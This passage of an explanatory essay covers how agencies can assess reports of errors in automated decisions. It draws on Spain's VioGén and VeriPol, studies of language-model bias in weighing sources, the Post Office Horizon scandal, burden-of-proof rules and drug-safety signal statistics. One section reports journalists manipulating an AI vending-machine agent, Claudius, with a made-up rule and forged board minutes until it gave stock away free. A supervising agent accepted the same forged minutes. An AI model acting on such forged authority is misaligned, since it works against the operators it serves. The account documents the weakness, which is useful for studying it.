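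The Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén, replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed, some of them more than a year after the first assessment or by a different partner. The ministry also said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40 to about 15 per cent of cases. The ministry is right about rarity, since no questionnaire could identify three women in 10,000 without also flagging many others. The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence, because laws and policing changed over the same years and, as Eticas notes, nobody could ethically withhold the system from a comparison group.

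Some of the errors probably began in the interview. A police report says Hemid was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said the police never questioned them. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly got low scores because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to the officers, some of whom she knew personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her score rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

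Eticas found similar problems when it interviewed 31 women who had been through the system. More than 80 per cent described difficulties with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock, and 35 per cent had never learned their risk level. Eticas found the women through a network of survivors, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of gender violence research, dismissed the audit because it did not use VioGén's own data. This is a good reason to doubt any estimate of the error rate, although the ministry had not taken up Eticas' offer of a free, confidential audit with access to the data. It is little reason to dismiss the interviews, since a database of completed forms would not record that a woman misunderstood a question.

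The current version, VioGén-2, has been in place since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set new rules for it from mid-2025. The rules abolish the "negligible" level, partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. An officer, never the victim, must fill in the form and try to check her account with witnesses, relatives and documents. The officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the software. The software does not learn from new cases or change its own cut-offs.

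Most women still get the lowest score. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports 106,549 active cases at the end of August 2026, of which 89,016 (84 per cent) were rated low risk and 21 extreme. Madrid's regional government wants the questionnaires reviewed because three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners there since October 2025 had been rated low risk. That is about the proportion expected by chance, given that 84 per cent of all cases have that rating. Four cases are also too few to judge the new version.

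### VeriPol: lie detection from word counts

Spain's National Police also used software to judge whether reports were true. VeriPol, introduced in 2018, checked the wording of police reports for signs that a robbery was invented. *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), by the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio, explains that VeriPol's developers used statistical methods to find the words that distinguished 534 true reports from 588 false ones, all from 2015. "Lawyer", "insurance", "behind" and "iPhone" made a report look false, while "bus" and "number plate" made it look true. A victim of a real robbery might have needed some of the suspicious words to describe what happened.

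The police claimed that VeriPol was more than 90 per cent accurate, and Eticas gives the figure as 91. In a 2017 pilot in Malaga and Murcia, 83.54 per cent of the people whose reports VeriPol flagged as false later confessed. These confessions are better evidence than the test on old reports, but they are not independent of the software, because officers may question someone harder once it has flagged them. The pilot figure also leaves out the false reports that VeriPol missed.

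Even 91 per cent accuracy would be much less useful in practice than it sounds. More than half of the reports used to develop VeriPol were false, but when the police ran 49,702 complaints through it in 2019, they concluded, using VeriPol and other means, that only 2,338 (4.7 per cent) were false. If VeriPol had been right about 91 per cent of both true and false reports, the result would have been as follows.

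| | False reports | True reports |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,338 | 47,364 |
| Flagged as false | 2,128 | 4,263 |

Two out of three people under suspicion would have been telling the truth. The real proportion could be lower, since the police may have missed some false reports, or higher, since accuracy usually falls on new cases.

Researchers at the University of Valencia criticised the assumption, based on the large number of unsolved robberies, that 57 per cent of violent robbery reports are false. They also pointed out that officers write the reports, so VeriPol analysed the officer's words and not the complainant's. The police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024. The ministry said this was because its results were not valid in court, which leaves open whether they were accurate.

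### How language models weigh sources

A language model can use the meaning of a whole letter, so it might judge reports better than a word count does. But several experiments published in 2026 found that features with little connection to the truth can have large effects on whether models treat a source as credible.

One such feature is technical presentation. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number. In one version, most sources put a company's customer retention at about 82 per cent, while an analyst put it at 49 per cent, with a margin of error from 48.97 to 49.03 per cent. With 2,400 customers in the study, the margin should have been about four points wide, so the analyst's figures were impossible.

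The researchers measured how far the model moved from the other sources towards the analyst:

weight = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

A weight of 0 means the model ignored the analyst, and 1 means it agreed completely. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55 per cent, which is a weight of 0.8 to 0.9. Across the experiment, the models gave a source a lot of weight if it plausibly described its method, and more if it added valid statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much weight as valid ones. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect.

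All six models nearly always spotted the impossible margin when they saw the analyst's claim alone and were told to review the statistics, but they also criticised every valid claim they saw under those instructions. Telling them in the chat exactly which statistical errors to look for had mixed results. It cut the weight Opus 4.5 gave to impossible statistics by 0.39 and to valid ones by 0.18, so the model distinguished them somewhat better but also trusted good evidence less. Some other models gave more weight to both. A benefits agency should leave sums to ordinary software, which can check whether the amounts in a letter add up, regardless of how precise they look.

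Models also respond to a source's authority. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and varied the source named above each table. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. A model with this preference would tend to favour a benefits agency's file over a claimant's letter, which is the wrong starting point when the claimant disputes the file. Repeating the claim from the less trusted source could reverse the preference, although repetition added no evidence. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent while keeping most of the original preferences.

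Small changes in wording can also affect how much weight a model gives a statement. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this by having models estimate the probability of a statement before and after reading one new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the hearsay version moved the estimate less, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, and the experiment had no correct answer to show how large it should be. But if a model writes "the claimant alleges that she had no job" and "the record shows wages in July" in a summary, the next model to read it may favour the record because of the verbs. Writing "the claimant states" and "the employer states" would treat them equally.

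### Descriptions of the reporter

A model may also ignore a report because of how someone described the person who made it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested this with a game in which Bayes' rule gives the right answer. Suppose 80 per cent of the chips in one urn are red, and 80 per cent of those in another are blue. A reporter draws a chip from one of the urns and announces its colour, truthfully 80 per cent of the time. The probability of hearing "red" is then

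- 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if the chip came from the red urn
- 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if it came from the blue urn

The likelihood ratio is 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1. The model has to estimate how truthful the reporter is. If its estimate is 50 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence either way.

The researchers ran 6,600 sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, changing only the description of the reporter. In the configuration with the widest racial gap, the model gave the 50 per cent answer for 46 per cent of reporters described as Black and 9 per cent of those described as white. Models often justified this answer as impartial, on the grounds that they had not used the person's race. When they gave an estimate instead, they rated Black reporters as slightly more trustworthy than white ones.

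An audit could easily miss this by looking only at cases where the model makes an estimate. If the model rated both groups as 80 per cent truthful in those cases, the audit would find no difference. But average trust, including the 50 per cent answers, would be 66 per cent for Black reporters (0.54 × 80 + 0.46 × 50) and 77 per cent for white ones. The effect resembles testimonial injustice, but Arnold and colleagues attribute it to training meant to prevent prejudice.

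Obvious instructions made the models ignore more reports. Warning them that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the share they ignored, and telling them that descriptions of reporters were irrelevant led them to ignore most reporters, including those with no description. Feedback worked better. When models learned after each of 12 rounds whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records fell below two percentage points in four of the five configurations tested.

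An agency can't give such quick feedback, because investigations take months. It can remove descriptions of the reporter before the model rates a letter, although a letter about a disability benefit will usually still reveal a disability. It should also send any letters the model leaves unrated to a clerk, and track how often this happens for each group.

### Whether the results apply to the next model

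*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gives a strong reason not to assume that a finding about one model holds for another. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed about a fact, and gave each source a record of how often it had been right. They then swapped the records and measured how much more often the model chose the source that now had the better record. They also varied whether reports came from separate observations or from one observation that several people had passed on.

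| Model | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 points | 70 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 points | 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 points | 55 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 points | 27 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 points | 0 points |

All five models could identify the source with the better record at least 98 per cent of the time, so the differences between them came from how they used that information. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company but behaved in almost opposite ways. If an agency upgraded from one to the other, its system might stop distinguishing five separate complaints from one complaint that five people had copied. Stating a rule for weighing evidence made two mid-sized Qwen models 39 and 47 points more sensitive to track records, so careful instructions can sometimes help.

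The findings about authority and repetition are the least certain to hold today, because Schuster and colleagues tested older open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. Pradhan and Goley tested newer models, but those are no longer the strongest either. The hearsay experiment included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its result is more likely to apply to current systems. All these experiments used short, invented material, whereas a real complaint may run to several pages and mix facts, guesses and anger.

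The agency could test its model on 200 of its own reports that investigators have resolved, along with copies that each differ in one respect, such as polished wording, a mention of the writer's nationality, or "my neighbour says" in place of "I saw". A somewhat lower rating for the neighbour's version would be reasonable because it is second-hand, but if ratings change when the evidence has not, the model is responding to the wrong thing. The agency should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

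### Forged documents and an AI manager

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal let Claudius, an AI agent built on a model from the AI company Anthropic, run a vending machine in its newsroom. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers in a workplace chat. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, and many tried to talk Claudius into bad deals. One cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

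Anthropic then switched Claudius from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent as its chief executive. A reporter, Katherine Long, responded with a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She also supplied forged minutes claiming that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed on the news, the two agents discussed it, and the chief executive gave in, so everything was free again.

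Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which set up the machine, suggested that the long chat history had made Claudius lose track of its instructions. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Both may have contributed, but the supervisor was a weak check either way because it judged the same forged papers as Claudius. A second model that rereads a claimant's letter would be a weak check for the same reason.

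Claudius did better in Anthropic's own office, where Anthropic moved it to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 and gave it new tools and instructions but no new defences against manipulation. According to The Decoder, the shop became profitable and direct discounts fell by about 80 per cent. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafés. These ventures are evidence that AI agents have become better at running a shop, but they don't test whether an agent can recognise forged minutes. Today's much stronger models may well be harder to fool.

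A benefits agency can't rely on a language model to detect forged payslips, because even an excellent reader may find nothing wrong with a good forgery. The model can extract the employer's name and the amount, but the agency has to ask the employer or the tax office whether the payslip is real.

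## Checking a report against other evidence

An agency can check whether a payslip is genuine by asking the employer. To find out whether a decision was wrong, the agency also has to establish what its software did with the figures. The order in which staff gather evidence matters, because some of it can disappear while they look for the rest.

### The procedure

The claimant who stopped work in June received a lower payment in July because the agency had wages on record for that month. If the benefit is €500 a month, less half of any earnings above €200, and the software counted €900 of wages, she received €150.

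1. Preserve the decision record. A clerk copies everything stored about the decision to a place where the department that made it can't edit it, and suspends any scheduled deletion. Otherwise a software update or a routine clear-out could destroy the evidence.
2. Identify the disputed input or rule. The clerk turns the letter into a statement that evidence could disprove, such as "she earned nothing in July". This is a dispute about an input. If she accepted the €900 but objected to the agency counting holiday pay as wages, she would be disputing a rule, and no payslip could settle that.
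3. Obtain evidence that the operator does not control. The tax office would confirm the €900, but only because the agency got the figure from there. Her bank statement is independent, and it shows one payment of €900 in June and none in July. When the clerk asks the employer, it finds that it filed her June wages twice.
4. Re-run the decision with the corrected input. The clerk first runs the original inputs through a copy of the software version that made the decision. If the result isn't €150 again, the record is incomplete and further runs prove little. If it is, the clerk sets the July wages to zero and changes nothing else. The payment rises to €500, so the false wages caused the whole cut. A re-run can't test a disputed rule, because the software will apply the same rule again, as Robodebt's did. Someone who knows the law has to work out that payment by hand.
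5. Look for other cases with the same fault. The agency searches for everyone with wages recorded after they left the job, whether or not they complained. For the rule that mishandles two part-time jobs, recalculating the benefit of all 500 such claimants would uncover the 50 wrong decisions, including the 45 that nobody reported.
6. Record the finding and its reason. "Substantiated: employer filed June wages twice, software did not check for duplicates" helps the next investigator recognise the fault. If nobody could resolve the report, the entry should name the missing evidence.

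### What the log must contain

Nobody can re-run a decision or search for similar ones unless the software kept a log, a record it writes automatically as it makes each decision.

| What the log must contain | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Every input as the software received it, with its source and date | Nobody can tell whether the €900 came from the tax office or a clerk's typing |
| The software version and its settings that day | A re-run uses today's rules and may hide a fault that a later update fixed |
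| The rules applied and the result of each step | Investigators see a wrong total but not the step that caused it |
| Every later change, with the old value, the time and the person responsible | An altered figure looks like an original one |
| The faults that staff knew about in that version | Investigators may miss a bug that the supplier could have described |

If a language model contributed to the decision, the log should also include the model's settings and the full text it received. The same text can produce different answers, so the clerk should run the model on it perhaps 20 times. If five of those runs result in approval, the refusal depended partly on chance, which is a fault in itself.

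An operator could alter its own log, so an independent body should hold a copy, or at least a daily digital fingerprint. This is a short code computed from the whole file, and it stops matching if anyone changes an entry. A log that records no errors is reassuring only if the software could have detected the error in question.

A missing log is evidence that a decision was wrong only if wrong decisions lose their logs more often than right ones. If a server failure erased every record for March, right and wrong decisions were equally likely to lose their logs, and the likelihood ratio is 1. But suppose logs are missing for 6 per cent of wrong decisions and 2 per cent of right ones, perhaps because the crash that corrupts a calculation also interrupts the logging. The ratio is then 3, and a missing log raises the chance that a reported decision was wrong from 29 to 55 per cent.

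The agency will seldom know which of these situations it is in. In any of them, the agency, unlike the claimant, could have kept the log, which is a good reason for the agency to lose a dispute that the log would have settled. It should still file the case as "unresolved, log missing", because counting it as a proven software fault would mix calculation errors with record-keeping failures.

### The Post Office and Horizon

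Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local branches of the Post Office, a state-owned British company. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference.

Many sub-postmasters reported shortfalls they could not explain. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline dozens of times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 a judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton, who had represented himself, went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000. Others covered shortfalls from their savings, or pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid a theft charge.

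Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial for theft in 2010. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that she went to prison eight weeks pregnant, on her son's tenth birthday. His speech appears in *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes debates.

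Horizon's records outweighed these accounts partly because the sub-postmasters could not examine the software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate a fault. Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on branch transactions, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining it. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it investigated its own alleged losses and decided what evidence to disclose.

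In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a High Court case brought by 555 sub-postmasters that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, stopped the terminals in a branch from sharing records properly, so a transfer of cash could appear twice. It lasted from 2000 to 2006. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

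Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about faults during the prosecutions. According to notes of a meeting in 2010, the year of Misra's trial, a bug found at about 60 branches could affect court cases about Horizon's data. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than Misra had used, so it can't explain her shortfall. But it undermined the general assurance that Horizon was reliable, and nobody told her lawyers about the bug.

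The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. The public inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

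Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions as a class in May 2024, and ministers accepted that this might clear some people who really had stolen.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until its repeal in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Arbuthnot says Parliament repealed it partly at the request of the Post Office, which wanted to make its prosecutions easier.

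The repeal can't explain everything, though, because Section 69 was still in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls in Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders (2026) reported that the Post Office was still opposing a Capture appeal in June 2026. At Misra's trial, a Fujitsu engineer vouched for Horizon as a prosecution witness. Requiring an operator to prove that its software works achieves little if a court accepts the supplier's word as proof.

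The main argument for keeping some presumption is practical. In February 2026 the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the rule can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But she warned that a broad repeal could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill", because everyday cases depend on text messages, emails, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Thimbleby criticises the rule in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* but grants that it speeds up litigation and avoids technical examination. A phone nearly always displays the message that the sender typed, so demanding proof each time would be expensive and catch few errors. It would also let defendants who don't really doubt a message delay their trials.

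Baroness Kidron, who wants the presumption abolished, used the first point against it in the same debates, arguing that if computer evidence is everywhere, the law must not leave it untested. Lack of access is a more serious problem. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system, so the rule most protects faults that outsiders can't see. Arbuthnot's argument that all programs contain bugs is weaker, since a program with bugs can still deliver a text message correctly.

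Arbuthnot also described a letter in which Levitt listed stricter rules abroad. France, for instance, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot said those countries' courts have kept functioning. That is good evidence that stricter rules need not stop courts from functioning, but it doesn't establish that they prevent wrongful convictions.

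Much of this disagreement would disappear if the law treated a stored message differently from a result calculated by software, such as a Horizon shortfall or a benefit decision. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which advises on the rules of US federal courts, proposed something along these lines. Its draft Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output that is offered without an expert witness but would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The committee's May 2026 agenda listed the options as revising the draft, seeking another round of comments and studying it further.

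British reform has moved slowly. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. A year later, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, then replaced that proposal with a narrower amendment, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces. The amendment would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, expecting the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

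The withdrawal left the presumption in place, so anyone relying on or challenging it should check those rules for later changes. The rules govern only criminal courts, so changing them would not help most people disputing a benefit decision. The inquiry's final report may add pressure for reform, but by mid-2026 it had been delayed until September at the earliest, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

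### Who has to prove what

A benefits agency can set its own rule for disputes that the evidence doesn't settle. It could require the reporter to prove an error, or require itself to prove that the decision was correct. It could also place the burden of proof on the reporter at first, then take it on itself once the report passes a low threshold.

To compare them, take the agency's 1,380 reports, of which 400 concern wrong decisions and 980 concern right ones. Suppose investigators can settle 60 per cent of each group correctly, leaving 160 wrong decisions and 392 right ones without decisive evidence. Suppose also that a report meets the shifting rule's threshold if it makes a specific, checkable statement about something the reporter could know, such as "I had no job in July", and that 90 per cent of the unsettled reports about wrong decisions meet it, as do 20 per cent of those about right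 ones.

| Rule | Wrong decisions left standing | Right decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter proves error | 160 | 0 |
| The agency proves correctness | 0 | 392 |
| The burden shifts after a low threshold | 16 | 78 |

The best rule depends on how bad the agency considers each kind of error. Leaving a wrong decision in place may cause someone to lose their home, while overturning a right one usually costs public money. If the first error is more than about two and a half times as bad as the second, requiring the agency to prove its decision was right is better than requiring the reporter to prove it was wrong. On these figures, the shifting rule is better than either unless the first error is less than about half as bad, or more than about 20 times as bad, as the second.

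This advantage depends on the threshold separating the two groups. If half of each group passed, the shifting rule would leave 80 wrong decisions standing and overturn 196 right ones, halfway between the results of the other two rules. A threshold that requires payslips or technical proof would be even worse, because it would exclude true reports from people who can't get that evidence.

The rules also affect how people behave. An agency that wins whenever evidence is missing has little reason to keep good logs. If the reporter wins instead, vague complaints become worth sending, and the number of mistaken reports will probably rise above 980. The shifting rule limits both problems because vague complaints fail its threshold, and an agency without a log loses to a specific complaint.

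### How many reports to check

A full investigation can take days, so a large department can't investigate every report. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports and can investigate 400. It could investigate the 100 gravest, such as those about imminent evictions, and a random sample of 300 from the other 9,900. Random checks of reports miss people who never reported, so the department also needs to re-check unchallenged decisions.

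If investigators substantiate 60 of the 300, the estimate for the 9,900 is 20 per cent, or 1,980 reports. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 300) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 15.5 and 24.5 per cent, or roughly 1,530 to 2,430 reports. If investigators also substantiate 70 of the 100 gravest reports, the department adds 70 to each figure. This adds no uncertainty because the department checked all 100. Pooling the two groups would give 130 out of 400, or 32.5 per cent, and wrongly put the total number of correct reports at 3,250 instead of about 2,050.

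Checking only the persuasive reports would distort the estimate in a similar way. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 reports are persuasive and half of those are correct, while 980 of the 7,900 unpersuasive ones are also correct. Investigators who checked 300 persuasive reports would substantiate about 150. If they applied that rate to all 9,900, they would estimate 4,950 correct reports, two and a half times the real number. If they instead assumed that all the unpersuasive reports were wrong, they would miss 980 correct ones. Checking additional persuasive reports wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how many unpersuasive ones are correct.

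The department can still favour persuasive reports if it draws at random within each group and weights the results by the size of the group. With 150 checks in each, it would expect to substantiate about 75 persuasive reports and 19 unpersuasive ones. The estimate for the whole is then

(2,000 × 75/150 + 7,900 × 19/150) / 9,900 ≈ 20%

The margin of error is still about 4.5 points, but investigators would find about 94 correct reports instead of 60.

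Unresolved cases can create more uncertainty than sampling does. If investigators substantiate 60 of the 300 reports in the simple random sample but can't resolve another 45, the share of correct reports in the sample could be anywhere from 20 to 35 per cent. Quadrupling the sample would halve the 4.5-point margin of error but leave that 15-point range about as wide, so the department may learn more by keeping better logs than by checking more reports.

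## Finding a pattern in many reports

A department that investigates a random sample of its reports learns what share of them are correct. It may still miss that 40 reports describe the same mistake, especially if different clerks handle them. Drug regulators have long had this problem with reports of side effects, and they use simple statistics to decide which reports to read closely.

### Proportional reporting ratios

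Suppose an ombudsman's office receives complaints about many automated systems, including 200 about one that matches benefit claimants with tax records. Forty of the 200 allege that the system confused the claimant with someone else.

| | Mistaken identity | Other complaints | Total | Share alleging mistaken identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This system | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All other systems | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 | 5% |

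The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other, 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed it for the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. They counted a drug and a symptom as a signal, a pattern worth investigating, if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and a statistic called chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what equal shares would produce, and it exceeds 4 by chance alone a little less than 5 per cent of the time. In the ombudsman's table it is about 84, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

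If mistaken identity were as common in these complaints as in complaints about other systems, the office would expect 10 such complaints in 200. It received 40, which is a good reason to look at how the system matches names. But this doesn't show that the system confuses people four times as often as other systems do, because the calculation uses only complaints, and the 40 could come from 1,000 decisions or from 10 million.

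The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If the operator repaired its website and 100 unrelated complaints disappeared, the share would rise to 40 in 100 and the ratio to 8, even though the system confused as many people as before. A system that drew five times as many complaints of every kind as its rivals would have a ratio of 1 for each kind.

Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Seventy per cent were known reactions, which is good evidence that the method finds real problems. Another 13 per cent probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17 per cent needed further evaluation. An ombudsman should also expect some signals that come from the circumstances of the people a system handles rather than from a fault in the system. For example, a system that handles many people with common surnames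 will attract complaints about mistaken identity even if it matches names as well as any system could.

A ratio based on few reports is unreliable. Forty complaints out of 200 give a ratio of 4 with a 95 per cent range of about 3.0 to 5.4, while four out of 20 give the same ratio with a range of about 1.7 to 9.7. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) therefore advises looking at the lower limit of the range. It warns against requiring the lower limit to be much above 1, because a drug that raises a risk only modestly would then be missed. It also reports that calculating ratios separately by age group or region improved results in large databases, though a small database may have too few cases in each group.

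Regulators still have to assess a signal after they find it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the EU's database received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, and the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, such as medical journals. The EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. The agency's 33 equal about 3 per cent of the number of potential signals its staff reviewed. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new information for patients and doctors, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still under assessment.

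### Raw counts and the US vaccine database

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Patients and families may report, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some events. Its totals are counts of reports, not of confirmed vaccine injuries.

Suppose 10 million people receive a harmless vaccine, and one in 10,000 of them would have died in the following week anyway. Then 1,000 people will die within a week of vaccination. If doctors and relatives report 300 of those deaths, then all 300 reports are truthful, but none is evidence of harm. To find out whether the vaccine kills anyone, researchers have to compare deaths among vaccinated people with the number expected among similar unvaccinated people.

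Even the number of reports can be misleading. The EU's 1.77 million reports concerned only about 1.13 million cases, because each follow-up counts as another report. The BMJ, a medical journal, found in 2023 that the public version of VAERS contained only the initial reports, while officials kept later updates and corrections in a separate system to protect patients' confidentiality. Anyone using the public data could be counting cases that officials had since corrected.

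In 2025 a memo from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tied deaths to COVID-19 vaccination and mentioned VAERS. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) pointed out that the FDA had not yet disclosed the sources and methods behind this conclusion, and that VAERS holds unconfirmed reports. Investigators may well be able to establish that a vaccine caused a particular death, but they need evidence beyond the report, such as medical records and tests for other causes.

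A second dispute is about the opposite mistake of treating the absence of a signal as proof of safety. Wiseman, a critic of the US health agencies, told the Senate that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was supposed to use the proportional reporting ratio, while the FDA used a more complex statistical model. Both methods compare one product's reports with those in the rest of the database, which creates a problem called masking. During the pandemic, reports about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines filled much of the database, so if both caused the same side effect, the reports about each vaccine made the number for the other look normal.

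The effect can be large. Suppose that, in the ombudsman's example, the supplier sold a second matching system with the same fault, which drew 6,000 complaints, 1,200 of them about mistaken identity. Adding these to the comparison group gives it 1,500 mistaken-identity complaints out of 12,000, or 12.5 per cent. The first system's ratio falls from 4 to 0.20 / 0.125 = 1.6, below the usual threshold, although its own complaints have not changed. Leaving the second system out of the comparison restores the ratio to 4.

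Senator Ron Johnson's subcommittee alleged in an interim report in April 2026 that officials had ignored an FDA scientist, Ana Szarfman (Lucas, 2026, *Senate Report*). Using a method that corrected for masking, Szarfman had found dozens of statistically significant signals for the COVID-19 vaccines. In September The BMJ published an investigation with similar claims. The vaccine researcher Helen Petousis-Harris responded that it would deserve serious scrutiny if regulators knew of the limitation and discouraged staff from testing alternatives, but that one method's failure doesn't show that vaccines caused the many conditions people had reported (Tribe, 2026, *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*). The FDA's method missed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, but other analyses, some of them also based on VAERS, identified it in 2021, and further investigation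 established it as a rare side effect.

Both criticisms can be right. Most of the signals that Evans and colleagues found were known reactions or effects of the underlying disease, so dozens of signals don't mean dozens of new side effects. Each signal still needs checking, though, and an agency that discourages its staff from looking cannot tell which ones matter.

### Comparing reports with everyone affected

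An operator can avoid masking by comparing reports with the people its system deals with, instead of with reports about other systems. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that tests, while reports are still arriving, whether a system harms some group more than others.

The method starts from a reference population, which is everyone eligible to have the experience in question, such as everyone who applied for a loan or received a vaccine. The operator must know what share of this population belongs to each group. Groups can overlap, so one person may count as a woman, as a person under 25 and as a woman under 25. They need not be demographic either, and could be people whose cases went through a particular version of the software. The first quantity to calculate is

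over-representation = group's share of reports / group's share of the reference population

If a group makes up 8 per cent of applicants and sends 14 per cent of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Its members may suffer more harm, or they may report more. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the share of people who report divided by the share of people harmed. The ratio counts all reports, including mistaken ones, so it can exceed 1.

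Write R for reporting, H for being harmed and G for belonging to the group. The report-to-incidence ratio is then

- ρ = Pr(R) / Pr(H) for the whole population
- ρ_G = Pr(R given G) / Pr(H given G) for the group

The quantity of interest is the relative risk, Pr(H given G) / Pr(H), which is how many times as often the group suffers harm as the whole population does. The proof has three steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, over-representation equals Pr(R given G) / Pr(R).
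2. Substituting the two definitions turns this into (ρ_G / ρ) × relative risk.
3. Suppose over-representation is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the population's. Then β ≤ b × relative risk, so the relative risk is at least β / b.

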